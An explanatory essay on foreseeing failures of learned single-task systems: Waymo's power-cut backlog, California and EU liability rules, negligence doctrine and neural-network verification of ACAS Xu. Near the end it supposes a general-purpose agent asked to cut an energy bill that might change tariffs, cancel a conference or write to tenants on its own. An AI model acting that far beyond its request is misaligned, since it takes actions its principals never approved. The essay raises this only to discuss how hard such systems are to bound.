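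In the example, the cars would meet up to 9,600 dark signals an hour, more than the 7,000 Waymo reports its cars crossed during the whole Saturday. If those crossings had been spread evenly over the six hours before the suspension, and half had led to a one-minute request, they would have kept ten operators busy. A backlog therefore suggests that requests were bunched together, answers took longer than a minute, or few operators were free. Waymo has not published the number of requests or how long each one took.

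The power cut also reduced the help available to the cars. Waymo's own facilities lost power, and crowded streets slowed anyone sent to fetch a car. Calls to the city's emergency number were about 40 percent above average, so the police officers and firefighters who might have moved stalled cars were busy too. A second fallback helps little if the event that overloads the first also disables the second.

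There had been an earlier warning on 8 June 2025. During another emergency in the city, dispatchers called Waymo's line five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. It took a text message from the mayor to get the problem dealt with.

### When stopping is safe

A driverless car that cannot continue its trip has to reach a safe state, which engineers call the minimal risk condition. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard that sorts automated driving into levels. Within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed to drive in, a Level 4 car has to reach this state by itself and cannot depend mainly on an immediate human response.

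For a single car, stopping is often the right choice. It cannot run anyone over while it stands still, and other drivers can usually go round it. But if three cars stop at the same junction, there may be no room to go round, and the traffic behind them soon fills the previous junction too. Smith noticed in pictures from that Saturday that some Waymo cars were blocking others, so that one could leave only after another had moved. He points out that this is hard to sort out if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. Whether stopping is safe depends partly on how many other cars have stopped, and a car's sensors detect only the few around it.

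Smith also doubts that a car waiting in a traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition. He has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum requirement for that condition. If a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he would arguably class it as Level 3, which relies on a person as the fallback.

Designers could test such a requirement. For example, a car that has waited a minute without an answer might have to turn into a side street or pull up at the kerb by itself. This needs no operator or telephone network, although kerb space would run out if hundreds of cars tried to use it at once.

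### More operators, fewer requests or fewer cars

The same invented fleet can be used to compare remedies.

| Change | Average wait for an operator | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| None (800 cars, 20 operators, requests at half the signals) | 29 minutes | 600 |
| 40 operators | 9 minutes | 400 |
| 400 cars withdrawn | 9 minutes | 200 of the remaining 400 |
| Requests at one signal in ten | A few seconds | About 16 |

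Doubling the number of operators shortens the wait for help as much as halving the fleet does, because the wait depends on the number of cars per operator. The wait falls far more if each car sends fewer requests.

Hiring enough operators for the worst day is also expensive, since fewer than two of 80 would be busy on an ordinary day, and extra operators would not help a car that has lost its connection. Waymo told the city's supervisors in March 2026 that it can provide more remote help when demand rises, but on 20 December it had too little for at least an hour. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that the episode shows a need to regulate remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

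Asking less often also carries a risk, since Waymo added the checks to prevent bad crossings. The company should be able to estimate from its logs how much protection they give. If operators had agreed with the car in all of 3,500 checks, for instance, the true rate of disagreement would very likely be below 1 in 1,100. Whether that is low enough depends on how serious the consequences are when a car crosses at the wrong moment.

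Fleet-wide detection lets cars request confirmation less often without dropping the check everywhere. When several cars report dark signals in the same district, one person can confirm a power cut for all of them. Waymo has since built a similar system, in which a sudden rise in requests about dead signals sets off an internal alert and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. The company has not published a test of how many fewer. The mark is also a new common cause of failure, because if staff apply it to the wrong district or leave it on after the power returns, every car there will request too few confirmations.

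Withdrawing cars works only if it starts early, because the cars must drive out through the same junctions where signals have failed. Waymo suspended its service almost six hours after the first signals failed and about an hour after requests surged, and the city received most of its reports after the suspension. In the example, 20 operators can serve about 220 cars without a lasting queue, so most of the fleet would have to be off the road before signals fail across the city. A sensible plan would use fleet-wide detection first and begin withdrawing cars as soon as waiting times grow, even if the cause is not yet known.

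### One task in an open environment

A driverless taxi is a single-task system by the definition used for the office controller and the sepsis alert. Its output is steering, braking and acceleration, and its purpose is to carry people from one place to another. But it has to do this in a wide range of conditions. The runway detector's designers could limit it to clear daylight and images with exactly one runway. A taxi company can restrict its cars to certain districts or keep them off the road in bad weather, but it cannot restrict what other people do in the street. The cars will meet parades, burst water mains and police officers waving them through a red light.

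On 4 July 2026, large crowds came to see San Francisco's fireworks. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show, and that others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, said that the cars travel in a long line and that if the first is confused, the rest stop moving.

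No power cut was involved, so an alert for dead traffic signals would not have helped. Much as in December, many cars had stopped where they blocked one another. An alert based on the number of cars stopped in a traffic lane for more than two minutes would cover both days, as well as causes nobody has listed. California already requires companies to report stops of that length when a car cannot proceed without help. The alert would need a separate threshold for ordinary congestion, since cars also stop for two minutes in normal traffic jams.

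As in the office, only a few outcomes are unacceptable: a car can hit something, endanger its passengers or obstruct other people. Measuring obstruction requires looking at the whole fleet, but most safety work on driverless cars concerns one car at a time.

### What California required in 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. During the December power cut, one dispatcher had spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Companies must also order their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of a message from local officials, and report immobilised cars. The department may limit fleet sizes when public safety requires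 it. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, and joint exercises with city departments to test them. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that the power cut raised no safety issue that needed new rules in the commission's proceeding. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed on 4 September, deals with exemptions, permits, airports and similar matters and has no item on emergency planning. The commission can vote on it on 8 October at the earliest, and the proceeding remains open.

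A state law that the governor signed on 30 September, and that takes effect in July 2028, addresses the problem of shared operators more directly. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a company must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions it expects at one time, and enough staff to respond immediately to every request. If a fleet-wide failure could create a hazard or impede emergency crews, the company must immediately tell local authorities where its cars are.

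The company calculates that maximum from its own hazard analysis and capacity planning. For the invented fleet, it might be ten sessions if the company considered only ordinary days, but would be more than 70 if it considered a city-wide power cut. The duty to respond immediately also does not apply when a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control cuts off a car. A long power cut or an earthquake could easily cause such a failure, so the cars will still need a safe way to clear the road without contacting anyone.

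## What product law expects a producer to foresee

California's new rules apply to one industry. The producer of an office climate controller works mostly under general law. If somebody is hurt, a court may have to decide whether the producer should have prepared for the condition that led to the injury. The test depends on whether the claim is about a defective product or about carelessness.

### Software as a product

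*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) contains the EU's main rules on liability for defective products. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products. Under both, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

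The European Union's new *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product. According to its recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles, this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

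Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation. They can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property unless it is used only for professional purposes, and for the loss of data they do not use professionally. Much of what can go wrong in an office therefore falls outside the Directive. Wasted energy is a purely economic loss, and frozen pipes damage business property, so firms would have to rely on their contracts or other national law. If a burst pipe ruined an employee's own laptop, she could claim, even if she also used it for work.

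### What makes a product defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what the particular claimant expected. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, and Article 7 lists several that matter for a learned controller:

- the reasonably foreseeable use of the product
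- the effect of any ability to go on learning after sale
- the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, such as sensors
- the time at which the product left the manufacturer's control
- for a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so

The recitals extend foreseeable use beyond the manual to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour" and to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as when a user's concentration lapses. A manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour through learning remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, a rule that may be stricter than many developers expect.

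The point about preventing damage affects monitors. The example in the recitals is a smoke alarm, and if a producer sells a carbon dioxide alarm as protection for the people in a room, a court may well treat it the same way and count a failure to go off against it. A product that relies on an internet connection and becomes unsafe when the connection drops can also be defective, so a controller that runs in the cloud needs an on-site fallback.

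Warnings give producers only limited protection. Under the recitals, a producer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". If the controller had no monitors or fallbacks, printing the office team's list of deviations in the manual would therefore not make it legally safe.

### Control through updates, and the state of knowledge

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defence is unavailable if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided that cause was within the manufacturer's control. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, directly or through someone else. According to the Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government justified this exception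 when introducing its own bill by saying that such manufacturers can still prevent faults after the product has left the factory.

Learning on site can also restart the ten-year period after which most claims lapse. Under the recitals, a system that is substantially modified by continuous learning counts as entering the market at the time of the modification. Where safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. A producer who describes nightly retraining and its limits in that assessment can therefore argue that routine retraining is not a substantial modification and does not restart the ten years.

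Another defence concerns the state of knowledge. The manufacturer is not liable if it proves that objective scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product reached the market or while the manufacturer still had control of it. What this particular manufacturer knew is irrelevant. (In a 1997 case about the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice added that the knowledge must have been accessible.)

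For outlier conditions, the defence can be read as concerning the defect rather than the event that exposes it. Even in 2018, any engineer could have simulated an empty building and seen what the controller did. The defence should therefore fail for most of the deviations found in a guide-word exercise. It would still protect a producer whose controller let in a pollutant that nobody yet knew was harmful. The wording supports this reading, but courts have yet to apply it to a learned controller.

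Countries can also restrict the defence or exclude it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national legislation, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering.

### The design records as evidence

A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if a claim is plausible, and must presume that the product is defective if the manufacturer fails to do so. It must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely. The recitals list machine learning as one source of such complexity. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

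A court could demand the office team's table of deviations. The table would hurt the team's case if it listed a crowd of 600 people and the team had left out the monitor to save money. But a producer that never made a list would have little evidence to rebut a presumption with, and its ignorance would not be a defence. It is better to record why each deviation did or did not get a monitor.

A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) describes a late change to the German act that will let courts order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and software providers. To protect trade secrets, an independent expert can examine source code or training data first.

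### National laws at the end of 2026

Until a country passes a law to implement a directive, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. The deadline for passing these laws was 9 December 2026. With less than four months left, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven that had taken initial steps and five with no known progress. Germany published its act on 27 October.

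In early November, Eversheds Sutherland predicted in *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) that many countries would struggle to meet the deadline. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government said it would meet it. The wording will also vary a little between countries. Finland and Sweden, for example, plan to let claimants use the presumption about technical complexity without showing that their difficulties are "excessive", but Reed Smith doubts that the Directive allows this.

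In Britain, the Law Commission proposed on 8 October 2026 that software and AI systems should count as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) says the commission's final report is not due until late 2027.

### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The Directive leaves producers to work out how to make a product safe. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more specific, but its most detailed duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The table lists those duties that concern unmodelled conditions, with a counterpart from the office for each.

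| Duty | Article | Counterpart in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse | 9 | A manager forgets to enter a Saturday conference |
| Keep automatic logs | 12 | A record of commands, readings and alarms |
| Let a person oversee the system and stop it | 14 | A switch back to the simple rules |
| Make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults in itself and its surroundings | 15 | A second carbon dioxide sensor |
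| Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | 72 | A monthly comparison of forecast and measured temperatures |

Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve resilience but does not require them. It does require developers of systems that keep learning to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later learning. Under Article 73, providers normally have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it.

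These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates its publication to 24 July. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those embedded in products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope (2026).

An ordinary office climate controller probably meets the Act's broad definition of an AI system but is probably not high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must assess under EU safety law. It can also be high-risk because Annex III lists its use. That list includes safety components for critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. "Supply of heating" most naturally means a network that serves a district,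 not the radiators of one office, and a controller that only keeps staff comfortable isn't a safety component of such a network.

The answer could change if the same software also ran the building's smoke extraction. Cooling a data centre is a harder case, since the data centre may be critical infrastructure. Paul Weiss reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The final version may settle some of these cases. Until then, a producer near the boundary would be wise to record why it thinks its system is not high-risk.

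The Directive still applies to a producer outside the high-risk category, but without the automatic presumption that comes with breaking the Act's safety requirements. The duties in the table are still a sensible checklist for such a producer, because they closely match what a court would want to know.

### Negligence and the type of harm

Negligence is the other main route to compensation. In the United States, an injured person can claim negligence whether or not a court treats software as a product. They have to show that the producer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. The likelihood of an accident matters much more in a negligence claim than under the Directive.

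A well-known American formula comes from the judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it and L the loss if the accident happens. Suppose a second carbon dioxide sensor costs $400 over ten years. If the chance that its absence leads to an injury in that time is 1 in 500, and the injury would cost $300,000, the expected loss is $600, so the producer should fit the sensor. At 1 in 1,000 the expected loss is $300, and leaving it out would not be negligent. A court seldom has such figures, and these are invented, but a producer with good operating records can at least estimate them.

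The harm also has to be foreseeable. Courts usually ask whether someone could have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact way it happened. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that nobody could have expected, which burned a boy who was playing there. The House of Lords allowed his claim because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable.

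Soon afterwards, in *Doughty v Turner*, an English court decided the other way. An asbestos cement cover slid into a vat of very hot liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. A splash was foreseeable, but the judges regarded the eruption as a different kind of accident. A court that describes the harm broadly ("burns") will find more of it foreseeable than one that describes it narrowly ("burns from a chemical eruption"). The producer of the office system would want to describe the harm narrowly, as the result of a sensor that froze at 600 ppm during an unscheduled conference, while the injured visitor would describe it broadly, as the result of a crowded room without enough air.

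### Whether an obscure causal path should excuse the developer

A learned system strengthens the defence, because even its developers may be unable to explain its behaviour. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, argues that American courts should not accept this as an excuse. The paper considers only personal injury caused by agents that work with little or no human oversight, such as one that runs a home and switches on the stove while the resident is asleep.

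Abungu attributes the opacity and unpredictability of advanced AI to "abstraction choices" rather than to anything inherent in the technology. Developers make such a choice when they prefer accuracy and efficiency to a system whose decisions people can follow and predict. Because the developer made that choice, Abungu argues, it would be unfair to let the resulting unpredictability protect the developer at the injured person's expense.

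Abungu wants courts to keep the law as it is where it already favours injured people. Where a state uses foreseeability to decide whether a duty exists, its courts should accept broad categories of foreseeable harm, such as injury by an autonomous agent through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. The particular facts would matter only later, when the court decides whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote. Abungu also discusses scholars who reach similar conclusions. Gabriel Weil would hold a developer liable if the general risk was foreseeable, even if the specific harm was not, and Maarten Herbosch thinks it is enough for the category of harm to be foreseeable.

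The philosopher Andreas Matthias had already taken the opposing view in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that nobody can predict or sufficiently control a machine that keeps learning in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can fairly bear responsibility for what it does, and some harm will have nobody to answer for it. Abungu would reply that somebody decided to release such a machine. That answers the claim about fairness well, but it does not remove the practical gap. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, whom Abungu also cites, note that it is unclear how courts will decide which injuries are unforeseeable. Two judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same accident.

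The idea of abstraction choices makes another objection more pressing, which is that a developer may choose the less transparent method because it works better. In Syracuse, the learned controller kept the room far closer to its comfort range than the simple rules did. If an opaque system injures fewer people overall, it seems odd to hold its developer to stricter liability for choosing it. Under Abungu's proposal, a court could still find that the developer had taken reasonable care.

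The dispute matters less for an office controller than for an agent that can do almost anything on a computer. An engineer does not need to understand the network's calculations to foresee that the controller might close the damper while the room is full. In the EU, the Directive's treatment of learned behaviour also closes part of the gap for personal injury. Each country still sets its own rules for claims based on fault, because in 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for common rules on AI and fault.

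### A conference, a closure and a failed sensor

Suppose that a company sells the imaginary office controller in the EU in 2027 and goes on supplying updates.

In the first event, 600 people attend a Saturday conference in a building meant for 200. The manager forgets to change the schedule, so the outdoor dampers stay closed, and a visitor has an asthma attack. The producer should have foreseen both the crowd and the forgotten schedule, since companies do hold events in their offices and managers do forget things. It should have stated how many people the ventilation can serve, and fitted a monitor that opens the dampers without waiting for anyone. The manager's mistake does not reduce what the producer owes the visitor, because Article 13 rules out such a reduction when a third party contributed to the damage. (The producer may be able to recover some of the money from the building's operator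 under national law.)

It is less clear what safety the public may expect in a building with three times its normal number of occupants. If the fans could not have supplied enough air even with the dampers fully open, the controller may not be defective, and the fault may lie with whoever let everyone in. The visitor also has to show that the air caused the attack. Most of the 600 people would have no claim, because breathing stale air is not in itself an injury.

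In the second event, a pandemic closes the office in 2030. The producer of a product sold in 2027 could not call this unforeseeable, because a pandemic had already closed offices in 2020. But the most likely results are wasted energy and perhaps frozen pipes, and the Directive gives the firm no compensation for either. The cases that matter involve people in the building. A few employees may keep coming in while the controller supplies too little outdoor air, or the controller may retrain on data from the empty months and supply too little when everyone returns. The producer should have tested both cases, set a minimum airflow that learning cannot change, and warned operators about retraining during a closure. If the controller learned the wrong behavior by itself, that would not excuse the producer.

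Once the closure begins, the producer can still send updates, and it is liable for the lack of an update necessary for safety. It is unclear whether an update that provides more outdoor air becomes necessary when health authorities start to recommend it. The text gives no deadline, and scientists may disagree for months about how a new disease spreads. An employee who fell ill would also struggle to show that she caught the virus in the office and not on the train, although a court might ease the burden of proof if it found the difficulty excessive.

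In the third event, the carbon dioxide sensor sticks at 600 ppm and a visitor faints in a crowded room. The producer's position is weakest here, because the producer should have foreseen a failed sensor, checked for readings that never change, and told the owner how often to calibrate the sensor. If the sensor was defective from the start, its maker can also be liable, and the visitor can claim the full amount from either company.

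The producer might argue that the sensor wore out years after the sale. That argument could succeed for the sensor itself, but the software's failure to check the sensor's readings is a fault that existed from the first day and that an update could have fixed. The case is harder if the building's owner bought the sensor elsewhere. According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by recommending a brand, so the sensor might not be within the manufacturer's control. A court would still have to consider the foreseeable effect of such sensors on the controller. Judges, or the writers of a technical standard, will have to decide how much bad hardware a controller must tolerate.

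### Approving model updates in advance

A producer can be liable for failing to provide a safety update, but an update can introduce a new defect, and regulated products may need new approval after a change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this problem in medical devices through predetermined change control plans. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled device software in December 2024.

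A manufacturer submits the plan with the application for the device. The plan describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and includes a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and delivering the update to users. It also includes an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, provided that it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. A significant change outside the plan normally needs a new application.

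For a sepsis alert that the FDA regulated as a device, a plan might allow yearly retraining on each hospital's own records. The protocol could require an AUROC of at least 0.80 on patients whom the model had not seen, and a PPV of at least 15 percent both for patients with a viral infection and for those without. If the retrained model missed either target, the hospital would keep the old one. (These thresholds are invented.)

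Such a plan would not have made the pause in Michigan unnecessary, because retraining would still have needed weeks of data from new patients with confirmed outcomes. The plan also has to anticipate the kind of change, so a manufacturer that had planned only for new weights could not use it to add a virus test as an input.

Article 43 of the AI Act similarly provides that changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the documents for the original assessment. No regulator approves updates to an ordinary office controller, but its producer can write the same three-part plan and keep it with the initial risk assessment, where a court would look for it.

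## Why one task is easier to bound than many

Courts can reasonably expect a producer to foresee a harm only if the producer had some way of working it out. Every learned system described so far has a single task, and engineers often say that this is what makes the work possible, because nobody could do the same for a system that takes on whatever its users think of. That claim combines five others, which can be true or false separately:

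- Designers can describe the inputs the system will receive.
- They can define a correct output.
- The system can take only a few actions.
- Designers can trace how each action could cause harm.
- A simpler fallback exists, and somebody has tested it.

The sepsis model, for instance, can do little except alert the staff, but doctors often learn too late whether an alert was right.

### Deep Blue and behaviour that nobody can list

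Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, argue on philosophical grounds that breadth changes the problem. Their example of a narrow system is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play equally well, so its programmers, who wanted it to play better than they could, had to give up predicting individual moves. They could still predict that the moves would lead to a win.

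In chess that was enough. The machine could make only legal moves, and the worst it could do was lose.

A system that acts in many domains will meet problems its engineers never thought about. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that engineers cannot specify safe behaviour for such a system situation by situation, because they do not know what the situations will be. They would have to specify it through its consequences, for example by requiring that its actions not harm people. The system could meet that requirement only by predicting the distant effects of its actions. Because engineers could not check its behaviour in every setting, they would have to verify what it is trying to achieve. MIRI (2014), a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, similarly argues that a generally intelligent machine would have to cope with arbitrary environments as Deep Blue coped with arbitrary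 chess positions.

In the imaginary office, "Draw at least 2,000 litres of outdoor air per second on working days" is a local rule, and someone can check it with a flow meter. If the owner instead asks a general-purpose agent to cut the energy bill, the agent might change the electricity tariff, cancel the Saturday conference or write to the tenants about their thermostats. Rules about dampers don't cover any of these actions.

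The argument is convincing about general systems, but it does not show that local rules are enough for narrow systems, and a much-studied example suggests that they are not.

### Five inputs and five advisories

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examines an early prototype that replaced the table with 45 small neural networks, which together need less than three megabytes.

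Each decision depends on seven quantities. The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height determine which of the 45 networks to use. That network's five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees a second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees a second.

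This task is among the easiest safety-critical tasks to describe because the inputs are numbers with known ranges, there are only five possible outputs, and the main harm is a collision. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that no number of tests can show that a network never gives bad advice between the tested points.

### Proving a property for a whole range of inputs

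Each network has 300 hidden nodes. A node adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A node either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs zero. If engineers knew which nodes did which, the network would reduce to a linear formula. The simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities, could then check that formula for every input in a range at once. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of states.

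A toy network with one input and two nodes shows how to avoid trying them all. Let x be the distance in thousands of feet, in the range from 1.5 to 1.8, and suppose that the score for "clear of conflict" minus the score for a strong left turn is

D = 1 − max(0, x − 1) + 2 max(0, x − 1.7)

The lowest score wins, so the network can report "clear of conflict" only if D is zero or less. In this range x − 1 is always positive, so that node always passes its sum on and needs no further attention. But x − 1.7 can be positive or negative, so the check has to split into two cases:

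- If x is at most 1.7, D = 2 − x, which is at least 0.3.
- If x is at least 1.7, D = x − 1.4, which is also at least 0.3.

Two short calculations have covered infinitely many distances, and the network never reports "clear of conflict" at any of them.

Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, does this for the full networks. It searches for an input that would break the property. During the search, it lets a node's input and output disagree for a while and repairs them step by step, and it splits a node into its two cases only after five repairs. It also keeps tightening the limits on each node's value. Often, splitting about a tenth of the nodes was enough to settle the state of all the others. If the search ends without finding an input that breaks the property, none exists. (The program uses rounded arithmetic, which leaves a small gap in the proof.)

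One property states that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. It covers these ranges:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the other aircraft | Within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead |
| Its heading relative to one's own | 3.10 to π radians (177.6° to 180°) |
| Own speed | At least 980 feet per second |
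| Speed of the other aircraft | At least 960 feet per second |

Katz and colleagues tested the property on 42 networks, and it held for all of them. The proofs took 7.8 hours in total and required about 1,240 splits per network, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

The proof leaves out some nearly head-on approaches, though. Angles in this system run from −π to π, so a relative heading of −3.13 radians is also almost exactly head-on but lies outside the range the proof covers. Two aircraft approaching each other at these speeds get closer by at least 1,940 feet every second, so they cover the remaining 1,800 feet in less than one second. If they are already at the same height, a turn of three degrees a second cannot keep them apart. The advice is sensible but comes too late, so the aircraft's safety depends on what the networks advised during the minute before.

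Larger ranges were harder to check. Katz and colleagues tried to prove that one network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in height, but the program ran out of time checking the network's full range of inputs. The program also found an input that violated another property. The problem is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take a very long time in the worst case. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the technique to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

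### Collisions between aircraft that follow the advice

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice can still collide. Answering this requires a closed-loop analysis, which includes how the aircraft moves in response to each advisory and how its new position changes the next one. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed instantly, and another aircraft flying in a straight line at constant speed, all of which favoured the system.

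They worked backwards from collisions, starting with every state in which the aircraft were at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. For each, they calculated which states one second earlier could have led there under the networks' advice, then repeated the step. A search ended when no earlier states were left, or when it reached a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. Reaching such a state meant that an ordinary encounter could end in a collision.

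To keep the number of states finite, Bak and Tran rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. They could then run the network on each rounded state without analysing the network's nodes. The rounding gave them 1,267,200 groups of collision states to trace back.

Bak and Tran's search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also happened when they replayed the encounters without rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advice changed from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft jumped from −π to π. Both values mean "directly behind", and Bak and Tran suspect that the jump caused the collision.

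Random tests seldom find such cases. When Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million encounters at equal height, they found 17 collisions on average. When the difference in height was shrinking, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. The usual measure of such systems compares the number of near collisions with and without the system, so a system can do well on it and still steer some aircraft into collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

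They then looked for conditions in which the system was safe. They proved that it never collided if the aircraft's own speed stayed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies only to a version of the system that rounds its inputs. The original system collided again at 964 feet per second. This shows how designers can narrow an operational design domain until a proof succeeds, but airliners and most unmanned aircraft cruise below 1,000 feet per second (about 1,100 km/h).

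The Reluplex proofs cover one output at one moment, so these results do not contradict them. A collision can result from more than a hundred outputs in a row and the aircraft's responses to them. Similarly, a proof that an office controller opens the damper whenever carbon dioxide exceeds 1,200 ppm would not show whether the fans can clear the air in time.

The narrow task still helped a great deal. Two researchers could search the system's whole range of conditions, find failures, suggest causes for some of them and state when a modified version would be safe. (Their results concern the early prototype and do not show how later versions behave.)

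### Counting the possible inputs

If each of five inputs can take ten values, there are 100,000 cases, and a computer that checks a million cases a second can check them all in a tenth of a second. Ten values are far too few for ACAS Xu, because they would divide the distance into steps of about 6,000 feet, while the head-on property covers a range of only 300 feet. With 1,000 values for each input, there are 10¹⁵ cases, and the same computer needs about 32 years.

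The chiller-plant controller that Google developed with Trane read 50 sensor values. If each value had ten possible levels, there would be 10⁵⁰ combinations, and checking them at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10³³ years. Nobody can enumerate the inputs of this single-task system either.

Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible texts of 1,000 tokens is

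(10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

Most of these are gibberish, but far too many are not.

If difficulty is measured by the number of possible inputs, a network that only finds runways in images is much harder to bound than a chatbot with a 1,000-token prompt. A grey image of a million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take 256 to the power of a million forms, a number with about 2.4 million digits. The number of possible prompts has only 5,001 digits.

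Most single-task systems are manageable because their designers can limit what the systems do and have a simpler fallback ready to take over. The number of possible inputs cannot explain why single-task systems are easier to bound.

### Few actions, traceable harms and a fallback

The table applies the five conditions to four single-task systems and to a general-purpose agent. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes such agents as language models that people use for almost any task a person does at a computer.

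| System | Inputs | Correct output | Actions | Main harms | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu prototype | Seven numbers | Clear for some single advisories, hard to define for a whole encounter | Five advisories | Collision, needless turns | Outside the two analyses |
| Chiller-plant controller | 50 sensor readings | Low energy use within limits that managers found hard to list | 12 settings, each within a fixed range | Warm water, worn chillers, wasted energy | Old rules, which ran every second day of the trial |
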